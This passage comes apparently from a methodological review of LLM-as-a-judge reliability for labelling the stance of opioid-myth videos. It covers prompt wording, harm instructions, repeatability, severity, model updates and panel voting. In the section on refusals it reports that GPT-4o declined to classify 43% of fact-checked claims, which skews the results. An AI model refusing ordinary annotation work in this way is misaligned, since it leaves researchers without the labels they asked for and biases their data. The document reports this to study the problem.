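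With a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, the shift had the same direction but a different size. For summaries by Qwen3 8B, the estimated framing effect rose from 0.185 to 0.294. Two people compared 50 pairs of complete summaries without seeing the scores. They picked the goal-driven summary as the more misleading one in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, which combine framing with the other measures, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest scores.

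This is good evidence that a model can recognise slanted wording when it has a plain version for comparison and knows which side the slant would help. The MythTriage judge has neither a plain version nor a stated goal. Researchers could give it something similar, such as a neutral sentence about each topic on the myth list, and ask whether each excerpt goes further than that sentence. Without a comparison, subtle framing is easy to miss. In the Korean study, one article simply listed the benefits of a proposal to cut the number of seats in parliament. The model that labelled the segments failed to recognise this as support, which probably contributed to a neutral verdict on the whole article.

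### Harm

Prominence and framing are properties of the document, but harm is a possible effect of watching it, so an instruction to weigh harm changes the question from what the video communicates to what it might cause. If a new trial found that relapse after detoxification is deadlier than doctors had thought, a model told to weigh harm would have more reason to label the 12-minute video "supports", even though the video had not changed.

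A health agency may want that, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the result as a description of what speakers say, because "20% of these videos support myths" would then partly mean "20% of these videos are dangerous". Recording stance and potential harm as separate labels would avoid the confusion, and a researcher could still combine them later with an explicit weight.

The harm instruction in MythTriage pushes mainly towards "supports", because it concerns the harm of promoting a myth. But opposing a myth can also prevent harm. A video that spends seven minutes explaining why methadone doesn't merely replace one drug with another might keep some viewers in treatment. A judge that counted this benefit could reasonably find that the video does more good than harm, and the prompt neither requires nor rules out weighing the two.

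The instruction also doesn't specify whose harm counts. Advice to detox matters most to someone who takes buprenorphine, less to someone who has never used opioids, and in a different way to a parent deciding whether to pay for a relative's treatment. The expected harm depends on how many people from each group watch, how likely they are to act on the advice, and how badly it could turn out. A transcript contains almost none of this, so the judge has to assume an audience.

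Models that disagree on an overall verdict may still agree on which content is more harmful. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmfulness, and pick the better answer overall. When two models picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, compared with 64.2% for factual accuracy. If this carries over to opioid myths, two judges might agree that the half-minute about detoxification is the most dangerous part of the video but disagree on the verdict because one gives danger more weight.

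### Avoiding "neither"

The instruction to be conservative with "neither" reduces the evidence the judge needs to pick a side, like lowering the threshold in a fixed rule. It doesn't favour either side by itself, but it turns slight preferences into full verdicts, so a small lean from the harm instruction or from a bias in the model has more influence on the final counts.

Lee and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their prompt defines a neutral article as one with an objective tone that balances quotations from supporters and critics, so balanced articles fit that label. An instruction to avoid the label might have prevented Gemini from wrongly calling some supportive articles neutral, but it might also have forced many truly neutral articles to one side. The value of such an instruction depends on how common balanced documents are in the collection, which researchers can learn only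 by having people label some of the documents without the instruction.

A fourth option, "mixed", would let the judge label a video as balanced without calling it irrelevant. Researchers who need exactly three labels could then decide openly how to handle the mixed cases.

### How much the wording matters

Even if everyone agreed on what the judge should weigh, the wording of the prompt could still change the verdicts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human judgements on whether a long research report or a record of a coding session meets one stated requirement. They compared their default prompt with a "flexible" one, which accepts equivalent wording, and a "strict" one, which demands that the text meet the requirement explicitly and completely. The table shows how many points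 each change added to or subtracted from the models' balanced accuracy on the coding sessions. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on requirements that the text meets and on those it doesn't.)

| Model, strongest first | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
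| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The two weakest of the six models had the largest gains, but the strongest lost 9.2 points under the strict prompt, so capable models can also be sensitive. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 judgements on coding sessions, and some of the differences are probably noise. On the research reports, which are much shorter, no score rose or fell by more than 4 points.

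Stance labelling also involves a choice between strict and flexible reading. A strict judge might require a speaker to state that detoxification is effective, while a flexible one might accept enthusiastic directions to a detox clinic as support. These results suggest that one model could do better under the strict rule and another under the flexible one, even when both are scored against the same human labels.

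Asking for several judgements at once can also lower accuracy. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding session into one prompt, every model they tested did worse, often by more than ten points. For the research reports, accuracy changed little, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. A 12-minute transcript is shorter than the sessions or the reports, so asking about prominence, tone and harm together may lower accuracy only slightly, but the same can't be assumed for a three-hour podcast.

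Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changed something that should have made no difference at all. They reversed the numbering of a rating scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and left the descriptions alone. A judge that follows the descriptions gives a different number but the same rating. To allow for ordinary randomness, they also ran the original prompt twice and computed

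$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}},$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is how often the two identical runs agree and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is how often the original and reversed runs agree after converting the numbers back.

Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 0.02 in 30 of them. When rating summaries, Gemma 4 31B matched its own earlier score 97.7% of the time with the same numbering but only 80.8% with the reversed numbering. GPT-5.4 matched its earlier score less often with the same numbering, at 86.2%, but reversing the numbering lowered this by only about 4 points. A judge can therefore look very consistent because it is consistently biased toward high numbers.

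Most judges were least affected when they could check a summary's claims against the source text, and most affected when they rated broader qualities such as coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues offer this pattern as a hypothesis, since some results don't fit it. For example, safety was the second most affected ability on another benchmark, despite having fairly explicit criteria. Weighing prominence and harm is closer to rating broad qualities than to checking claims, which is a reason to expect problems there.

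The study tested only numbered scales, so it isn't direct evidence about a judge that answers "supports" or "opposes". It is relevant to a researcher who asks for a harm rating from 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings from both versions of the scale slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons.

More detailed criteria may also help. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied a method that educational researchers use to check exam questions. They made trivial edits to a judge's prompt (typos, line breaks and synonyms) and measured how much the judge's use of the scale varied across versions, relative to its average. When GPT-4o rated whether a chatbot's reply sounded natural, detailed criteria reduced this variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01.

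The pattern has exceptions. Detailed criteria made Gemini 2.5 Flash steadier on all five qualities it rated, but made Llama 4 Scout less steady on two. Adding reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less steady on all five. This was a small test on one dialogue dataset, and steady ratings can still be wrong. For example, telling a judge to measure prominence by running time would probably make its verdicts more stable, but it would also make the judge always ignore the title.

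Prompt wording can affect a study's conclusions as well as its individual labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for roughly one hypothesis in three. The choice of model and settings also contributed to these errors, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Still, a researcher who tried several harm instructions and kept the one that produced the expected share of "supports" labels could publish a misleading result without changing any data. Settling on one prompt before looking at the totals prevents this.

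Some moderation systems now use the written policy as the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, read a policy supplied by the user together with the content, and return a classification with their reasoning. A platform can then change its rules without training a new model, but a model that has only the written policy must interpret any vague terms itself. Human fact-checkers who apply Meta's test of whether false claims "predominate" can develop a shared sense of the word by discussing cases. A small edit to the policy could also change many of the model's decisions.

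### An experiment that would isolate one instruction

The 256 conflict cases in MythTriage would be enough for a useful test. Researchers could write seven versions of the judge's prompt: one with all five instructions, one with none, and five that each leave one out. They would word each version in three ways to separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of its wording. Running each wording three times on every case would produce 7 × 3 × 3 × 256 = 16,128 verdicts, well within the budget of a small project.

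The first step would be to count how many verdicts change in each direction and compare the total with how many change when the same prompt is run twice. Suppose that repeat runs almost never change a verdict, but removing the harm instruction changes 26 of the 256, with 20 moving from "supports" to "opposes" and 6 moving the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

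Accuracy would be harder to interpret because the human reviewers in MythTriage used criteria similar to the judge's, including harm. Without the harm instruction, the judge would probably match their labels less well, but that would show only that the judge and the reviewers had followed different rules. A fair comparison would need separate groups of people to label the videos with and without each instruction.

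Changes in the verdicts would also not prove that the judge had used an instruction for its intended purpose. The word "harm" might simply make it more suspicious of every video. To test this, researchers could edit the transcripts. They could lengthen the passage on detoxification from half a minute to three minutes, move it from the middle to the end, or replace it with an equally long passage on a less dangerous myth. If $s$ is the share of videos that the judge labels "supports", the effect of a prominence instruction on the judge's sensitivity to length is

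$$(s_{\text{long}} - s_{\text{short}})_{\text{with}} - (s_{\text{long}} - s_{\text{short}})_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose lengthening the passage raises the share from 20% to 50% with the instruction and from 20% to 40% without it. The instruction then adds 10 points of sensitivity to length. If the share rises by 20 points in both cases, the judge is just as sensitive to length without the instruction.

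### Estimating the weights a judge really uses

Researchers can also estimate a judge's priorities from its past verdicts. For each pair of answers, Cao and colleagues recorded which answer a judge had rated higher on each attribute, then fitted the formula

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers A}) \approx \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}).$$

Here $d_k$ records which answer has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A large weight means that the attribute strongly predicts the verdict. The weights describe the judge's behaviour, not the computation inside the model.

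Each judge's weights stayed nearly the same when the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. Weights differed more between judges, with an average correlation of about 0.6. Even when judges chose opposite winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific.

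This suggests that two judges given the same vague prompt will each supply the missing weights in their own consistent way. A researcher who gets the same verdict from repeated runs of one judge has learned how that judge weighs the evidence, but another model may weigh it differently.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether naming criteria in the prompt changes the judge's weights. For each dataset, they found the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels and listed them as criteria. "Alignment" in the table is how closely the judge's weights resemble those that best fit the reference labels, where 100 is a perfect match.

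| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

Naming the criteria made every judge more accurate, but the weights judges gave those criteria moved by very different amounts. For the smallest model, they moved away from the target even though its accuracy improved. A list of criteria gives the writer some influence over a judge's priorities but not direct control. Like the guidelines in MythTriage, these lists covered what to consider but not how to settle conflicts between the criteria.

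The alternative is to ask about each attribute separately and set the weights outside the model. Fitting the weights this way, with 256 human or reference labels per dataset, raised the accuracy of the same four judges by 1.7 to 4.1 points. For overall stance, a researcher could ask the judge how prominent, how favourably framed and how harmful each side of a video is, then fit three weights to human labels. The 126 human-labelled conflict cases in MythTriage might be enough to fit three weights, but certainly not 87. The fitted weights would reproduce the labellers' priorities, including any the labellers would not defend if they saw them written down.

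In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the criteria in its instructions. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which models compare chatbot answers. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores explained less than 10% of the variation in overall verdicts. Scores on most criteria also correlated with one another at above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between qualities that the instructions treated as separate.

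This seems to conflict with *JudgeProfile*, where the attribute comparisons predicted about 82% of the judges' verdicts. The two figures measure different things, but the number of attributes probably matters too. Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes and asked about each in a separate call. A judge's priorities may be quite predictable but differ from those in its instructions. If the MythTriage judge gave a lot of weight to how confident the speaker sounds, for example, separate scores for prominence and harm would explain its verdicts poorly even though the verdicts followed a pattern.

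### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The MythTriage judge returns a justification with each label, but these justifications don't establish whether it followed the guidelines. A justification can mention prominence even if prominence didn't affect the label, particularly since the required format puts the label first.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a judge's explanations by changing information that should have been irrelevant. The judge compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers kept the summaries the same but gave them no source labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. The judge's verdicts and explanations both shifted substantially towards the labels.

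They also measured whether the explanation changed in cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged. For example, if a judge calls a video "opposes" with or without the claim labels, but cites the detoxification passage only when a label points to it, its justification partly reflects the labels. Checking only the verdict would miss this.

It is reasonable for a model's judgement of overall stance to shift somewhat towards the claim labels, because they are evidence about the video. But a reader may mistake the model's justification for independent confirmation of those labels. A sentence such as "the speaker clearly rejects detoxification" may come from the transcript, or it may only restate a wrong label.

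Tapwal and colleagues propose Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion with quoted passages and can't change them later. It then scores the summaries using only those notes and ranks them by score. This procedure made verdicts and explanations considerably less sensitive to the labels than the ordinary prompt did. A stance judge could likewise quote the passages on each myth and note their prominence, tone and possible harm before it chooses a label. It could still pick unrepresentative quotations, but a person could check them against the transcript.

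Researchers can also test a judge's stated reason by deleting the passage it cites. If the judge cites the half-minute about detoxification to explain "supports", they can delete that half-minute and run the judge again. A change to "opposes" would be good evidence that the passage mattered. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason may be false, or the remaining support for abstinence and short treatment may have been enough. Deleting those passages as well would help distinguish these two explanations.

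## How consistent and how biased the verdicts are

GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 117 of the 126 conflict cases in MythTriage. That score doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would give the same verdicts again, whether another model would agree with it, whether its nine errors lean towards "supports" or "opposes", or whether a new version would change the counts. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a judge that calls every video "opposes" is consistent but badly biased. The totals can also be right when many labels are wrong, if the errors cancel out. Nobody seems to have measured all four for overall stance, so most of the evidence comes from studies of models that grade essays, compare chatbot answers or label health pages.

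### Repeating a verdict

The simplest test of consistency is to send a judge the same request twice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports such a test for three 2026 models, which judged a large collection of chemistry answers, essays, chatbot replies and dialogues against lists of criteria. The models judged about a tenth of the collection twice. On the second run, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 13.8% of its verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 12.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 7.4%. DeepSeek and Gemini ran at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable.

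Each model changed about 5% of its verdicts on yes-or-no checks of chemistry answers and 12% to 18% on five-level ratings of essays. An overall stance has only three possible values, which should make verdicts more consistent. But every conflict case has evidence on both sides, so a judge probably changes its verdict more often on these videos than on ordinary ones.

Researchers can run a judge several times and take the most common answer, but this works poorly on the closest cases. If a judge independently answers "opposes" 60% of the time on a video, the majority of nine calls will be "supports" about 27% of the time.

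Averaging repeated scores also can't correct an error that a model makes consistently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses in advance and had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between repeated scores made up only 7.8% of the total variation, and much of that came from running the models at a temperature of 0.7. For nine of the 12 models, a single call met a common standard of repeatability. But the best model's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained human graders on only one of four sets of English essays.

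A judge's verdicts can also conflict when the question changes form. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked models to score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and, separately, to pick the better of two. The scores and the choices conflicted on 23.32% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 27.95% for GPT-4o. The choices also conflicted with one another in 15.22% of Llama's sets of five answers and 24.33% of GPT-4o's, as when a model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

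Ties account for much of this. Wang and colleagues count it as a conflict if two answers get the same score but the judge prefers one of them, which is bound to happen often on a five-point scale. Their remedy is to ask for a score out of 100 and take the average over all the scores the model considered, weighted by their probabilities:

$$S = \sum_s s\,p(s).$$

Suppose a judge using the five-point scale gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. If the judge reports its most likely score, both answers get a 4, but their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6. The full method lowered the conflict rate to 14.89% for Llama and 22.60% for GPT-4o. Both are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

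Three stance labels are even coarser than five scores. A video that barely opposes the myths and one that attacks them for an hour both get "opposes". If the judge's probabilities for each label are available, researchers could keep them and have a person watch any video where "supports" and "opposes" are nearly tied.

### Judging the criteria together or one at a time

A judge of overall stance reads eight claim labels at once and might answer differently if it considered them one by one. In the closest test, again from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the same three models judged about 5,000 item-criterion pairs, once with all the criteria together and once with each criterion alone. The first column of the table gives the reruns described above, in which the model saw all the criteria both times.

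| Judge | Verdicts changed on an identical rerun | Verdicts changed between the two methods | Accuracy gained by judging all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 24.3% | 1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.4% | 11.6% | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.1% | 22.6% | 0.3 points |

The two methods were about equally accurate, but they often disagreed about individual items. On the items that the models judged three times, the share of verdicts that changed was 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points higher after a change of method than after an identical rerun. The two main runs took place eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of the difference.

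The small gains in accuracy for Luna and Gemini came from the essays. Without them, no model's accuracy changed by more than chance could explain. On the essays, Luna became much better at judging syntax (from 13.2% to 30.6%) but much worse at judging cohesion (from 44.6% to 32.6%). Overall accuracy hides these opposing changes, and a study's figures for each myth could hide similar ones.

Judging everything in one call also allows the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an essay influences its scores on separate criteria. Sunkavalli measured this effect as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after controlling statistically for each essay's quality and each judge's harshness. For six cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

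It isn't clear whether models have a stronger halo effect than people. The test Sunkavalli planned in advance suggested that they might, but it compared models' scores on Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones. A later check, which compared models and people on the same English essays, reversed the result. On one set, the models' correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the human figures changed a lot depending on which raters the statistical model included.

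For overall stance, the halo effect could cause the most error at the labelling step. A model that labelled all eight myths in one call might form the impression that the 12-minute video defends medication, then overlook the half-minute that favours detoxification. MythTriage mostly avoids this because GPT-4o labels each myth separately. At the final step, the judge is supposed to give an overall impression, so the halo effect is a problem only if researchers also ask for scores on prominence, tone and harm in the same call and treat them as three separate pieces of evidence.

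### How far judges agree

People who study human graders distinguish how a grader ranks essays from how strict the grader is, and they call strictness *severity*. Two graders can rank essays identically even if one scores every essay 20 points lower.

The 12 essay judges differed mainly in severity. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On the English essays, the two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The extremes of 11 models will naturally be further apart than two people, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models' severity still varied roughly 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

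A judge of overall stance also has a severity, the amount of myth-promoting content a video must contain before the judge labels it "supports". Suppose two judges rank ten videos with conflicting claim labels in the same order, from most to least supportive of the myths. One labels the top three "supports", the other labels the top six "supports", and each labels the rest "opposes". They give the same label to seven of the ten videos, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, but one reports that 30% of the videos support myths and the other reports 60%.

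The essay study gives an idea of how much harm a strict cutoff can do. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models.

MythTriage gives a rough estimate of how often two judges agree on overall stance. On the 126 conflict cases, GPT-4o made 23 errors and GPT-4.1 made 9. Their verdicts must have differed on at least 14 videos, because GPT-4o made 14 more errors, and on at most 32, because they agreed whenever both were right. Their agreement was therefore between 75% and 89%. Judging by their kappas, the two human reviewers agreed at a similar rate, although they labelled only half of these videos together.

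High agreement between models would not prove that they were right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, automated judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of items rated on a scale. On one set of chatbot replies, average agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and people, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Noisy human labels or unwritten conventions may explain some of the gap.

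### Which way the errors lean

If GPT-4.1 was as accurate on the 130 conflict cases it labelled alone as on the test videos, it made about nine errors. If all nine were wrong "supports" labels, they would raise the share of "supports" among those videos by 7 percentage points, but if they were evenly split between the two sides, the share would hardly change. Either way, the effect on MythTriage's overall share would be tiny, because the recommendation data has more than 164,000 videos. Such errors would matter more in a collection where conflict cases are common, such as one of long podcasts.

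*On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, by Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, provides evidence from health web pages on the direction of such errors. GPT-4o-mini graded pages from 0 to 2 on how useful they are to someone with a particular health question, whether they support the treatment in question, and how credible they are. The researchers compared its grades with human labels from a shared test for search engines, using 32 versions of the prompt and 20 random samples of 1,000 pages.

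| Quality | Lowest kappa of any prompt | Highest kappa of any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Support for the treatment | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Credibility | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The model judged support for a treatment, which is close to stance, moderately well once the prompt included the user's question. Adding the question to the plainest prompt raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.45. Results varied so much between samples that small differences among the better prompts mean little.

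GPT-4o-mini labelled far more pages "supportive" than people did. One page explained crystal healing and attributed it to the stones' "vibrational energy". The model labelled the page supportive, while the human labellers chose neutral. A judge with this tendency would probably treat some videos that merely describe a myth as promoting it. But the model's label for this page is defensible, and in another case Landrove and colleagues found that the model's label was right and the human one was wrong.

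In the Korean news study by Lee and colleagues, the errors were in the opposite direction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed more than half of the supportive articles. The studies used different models, languages and definitions of support, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A researcher can't assume that a judge's errors will be in the same direction on a new collection.

The model's credibility grades were nearly useless, with a kappa near zero, although people don't agree very well on credibility either. Landrove and colleagues cite earlier work with a median kappa of 0.44 between human raters. Despite the low kappa, the model's grades differed from the human ones by only about 0.35 to 0.45 on average. One explanation is that it gave most pages the same grade, like the judge in the earlier example that always answered "opposes". Another problem is that the model graded all three qualities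 at once, so one grade could have influenced another, and it returned only numbers, which left it no room to reason.

Judging credibility requires some idea of who made a page and why. For instance, the model gave high credibility to a page that seemed to be selling an ankle brace, but people rated it low. This is a reason to keep credibility out of a prompt about stance. If a judge discounts a speaker's statements because the speaker seems untrustworthy, its unreliable judgement of credibility will affect its more reliable judgement of stance.

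The effect on a study's conclusions can also vary between datasets. Landrove and colleagues used the model's labels to rank the search systems that had entered the shared test in three years. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, similarity to the ranking based on human labels was 0.72 in 2019, 0.15 in 2021 and 0.86 in 2022. A check on the 2022 data alone would have made the method look fairly safe.

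#### Refusals and languages

Refusals can also distort the results. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.31%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must exclude refusals, since GPT-4o answered only 57% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was 62.73% accurate but declined only 10.36%. If refusals count as failures, GPT-4o was right about roughly 42% of all the claims and Llama about 56%.

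All five models are now old, and they checked whether claims were true, which takes more outside knowledge than judging stance. The problem with refusals could still affect stance judgments. If a judge declined to label videos about fentanyl more often than videos about kratom, the labelled videos would no longer represent the collection. Recording refusals as "neither" would be worse, because it would make those videos look harmless.

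Saju and colleagues also found significant gaps between languages, with weaker results for underrepresented ones. Claims that sounded factual led to more errors than claims that sounded like opinions. This would be a problem for work on medical myths, which people usually state as facts. But GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into facts and opinions, and the researchers checked only 50 of its labels by hand.

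A judge's severity may also change with the language. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge of the Portuguese essays, but it scored all four sets of English essays below the human average. The essays, scales and human raters differed too, so language may not be the cause. Still, a correction based on English videos may be wrong for Spanish ones.

#### Political leaning and source names

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' credibility assessments of 47 American and German news outlets with expert ratings and public opinion. The assessments matched the expert ratings closely and public opinion less consistently. For American outlets, all three models' assessments were closest to the perceptions of people on the centre-left, but the pattern for German outlets was more mixed.

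This could be a political bias, but a model that simply agrees with the experts would also look centre-left if the experts' ratings are themselves closer to centre-left opinion. The study covers whole outlets, so it doesn't show how a model would judge a single video. If a model associates abstinence-only treatment with one political side, its verdicts on opioid videos might lean in that direction, but nobody seems to have tested this.

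The name of a source could also affect the verdict. In the study by Tapwal and colleagues, labels that named a summary's source shifted judges' verdicts even when the text stayed the same. The same could happen in MythTriage, where the judge reads a video's description and tags, which may mention a hospital, a news channel or a well-known podcaster. Researchers could test for this by replacing a hospital's name with that of an unknown wellness channel and running the judge again. The stance should usually stay the same, because the words about the myths would be identical.

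### New model versions

A study that measures the same platform every year may have to change judges, because companies update and withdraw their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. The last column shows each pair's agreement with human scores before and after the change, again measured by weighted kappa.

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Agreement with people |
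|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance could explain. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. The newer model's scores weren't always closer to people's. Sunkavalli ran all the models through one company's platform, so a change in the software around a model could have caused part of a shift. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

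In MythTriage, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 changed between 14 and 32 of the 126 verdicts, by the reasoning above. The switch brought the verdicts closer to the human labels, but it could have created a false trend if the study had used one model in the first year and the other in the second.

Researchers can keep a fixed set of documents and test each new version of the judge on it before using that version. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. A stance label carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so stance researchers would need a larger set. If a new version moved 10% of verdicts from "opposes" to "supports" and changed nothing else, a set of 60 documents with conflicting claim labels would show about six changes. If both directions were equally likely, all six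 changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Ordinary variation in the verdicts would add changes in both directions, so a set of 100 or more would be safer.

### Panels of judges

If single judges differ in severity and direction, it seems natural to have several vote. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in EVID-Bench, a test with 222 manipulated videos. People listed three to five false points for each video. An AI system searches the web and describes what is false about the video. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether the description matches each listed point.

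The EVID-Bench judges have a much narrower task than judging overall stance. They compare two short texts, one of which is a reference answer, and don't have to decide whether one point matters more than another. All three judges are also among the nine models being tested, so they may favour their own answers. The vote limits this bias because a second judge has to agree.

Yu and colleagues count a video as solved only if the system finds every false point. GPT-5.5, the best system, found 61.43% of the points but solved only 43.24% of the videos. The panel votes on whether the system found each point, and a fixed rule turns the results into a verdict on the video. Having each judge vote on whether the system solved the whole video might give a different verdict. Suppose a video has three points and each of three judges thinks the system missed a different one. Every point passes by two votes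 to one, so the video counts as solved even though none of the judges thinks the system solved it.

#### The discursive dilemma

The same thing can happen with claim labels. Suppose the rule is that a video supports myths if it promotes claim A and doesn't rebut claim B. Three judges label a video as follows.

| | A promoted? | B rebutted? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | supports |
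| Judge 2 | yes | yes | doesn't support |
| Judge 3 | no | no | doesn't support |
| Majority | yes | no | doesn't support |

If the judges vote on each label, the majority finds that the video promotes A and doesn't rebut B, so the rule gives "supports". But if they vote on the verdict, "supports" loses two to one. Every judge has applied the rule correctly, and the panel has no neutral way to choose between the results. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier described the same problem in courts with several judges.

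The two procedures also make different kinds of errors. Suppose each judge is right about each label 80% of the time and errors are independent. The table shows how often a panel of three reaches the correct verdict.

| What the video really does | Voting on labels | Voting on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes A, doesn't rebut B (supports) | 80% | 70% |
| Promotes A and rebuts B (doesn't support) | 91% | 93% |

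Voting on labels finds more of the supporting videos because the panel can correct an error about A and an error about B separately, even if different judges make them. Voting on verdicts is slightly better at avoiding false "supports" verdicts. A health agency that worries most about missing a harmful video might therefore prefer to vote on labels.

Voting on labels can hide a real conflict. In the example, only Judge 2 labeled the video as rebutting claim B, and the other judges outvoted it. If Judge 2 was right, the video will never reach the step that weighs the two sides, even though it should. Researchers could run both procedures, which takes no extra work once they have the labels, and have a person watch any video where the results differ.

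#### How much another judge adds

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If every pair of $n$ equally accurate judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their answers reduces noise about as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, three judges are worth about 1.7, and adding more could never raise the figure above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

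Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study how to combine votes when judges share errors. They borrow a formula that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Let $v_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For a given true answer, the probability of a whole pattern of votes $v$ is then proportional to

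$$e^{E(v)}, \qquad E(v) = \sum_{j} a_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\, v_j v_k.$$

Here $a_j$ reflects how readily judge $j$ votes yes. The term $c_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote yes together more often than the true answer explains, and negative if they tend to do so less often. Both terms can depend on whether the true answer is yes or no. If every $c_{jk}$ is zero, the judges are independent and the best method is an ordinary weighted vote.

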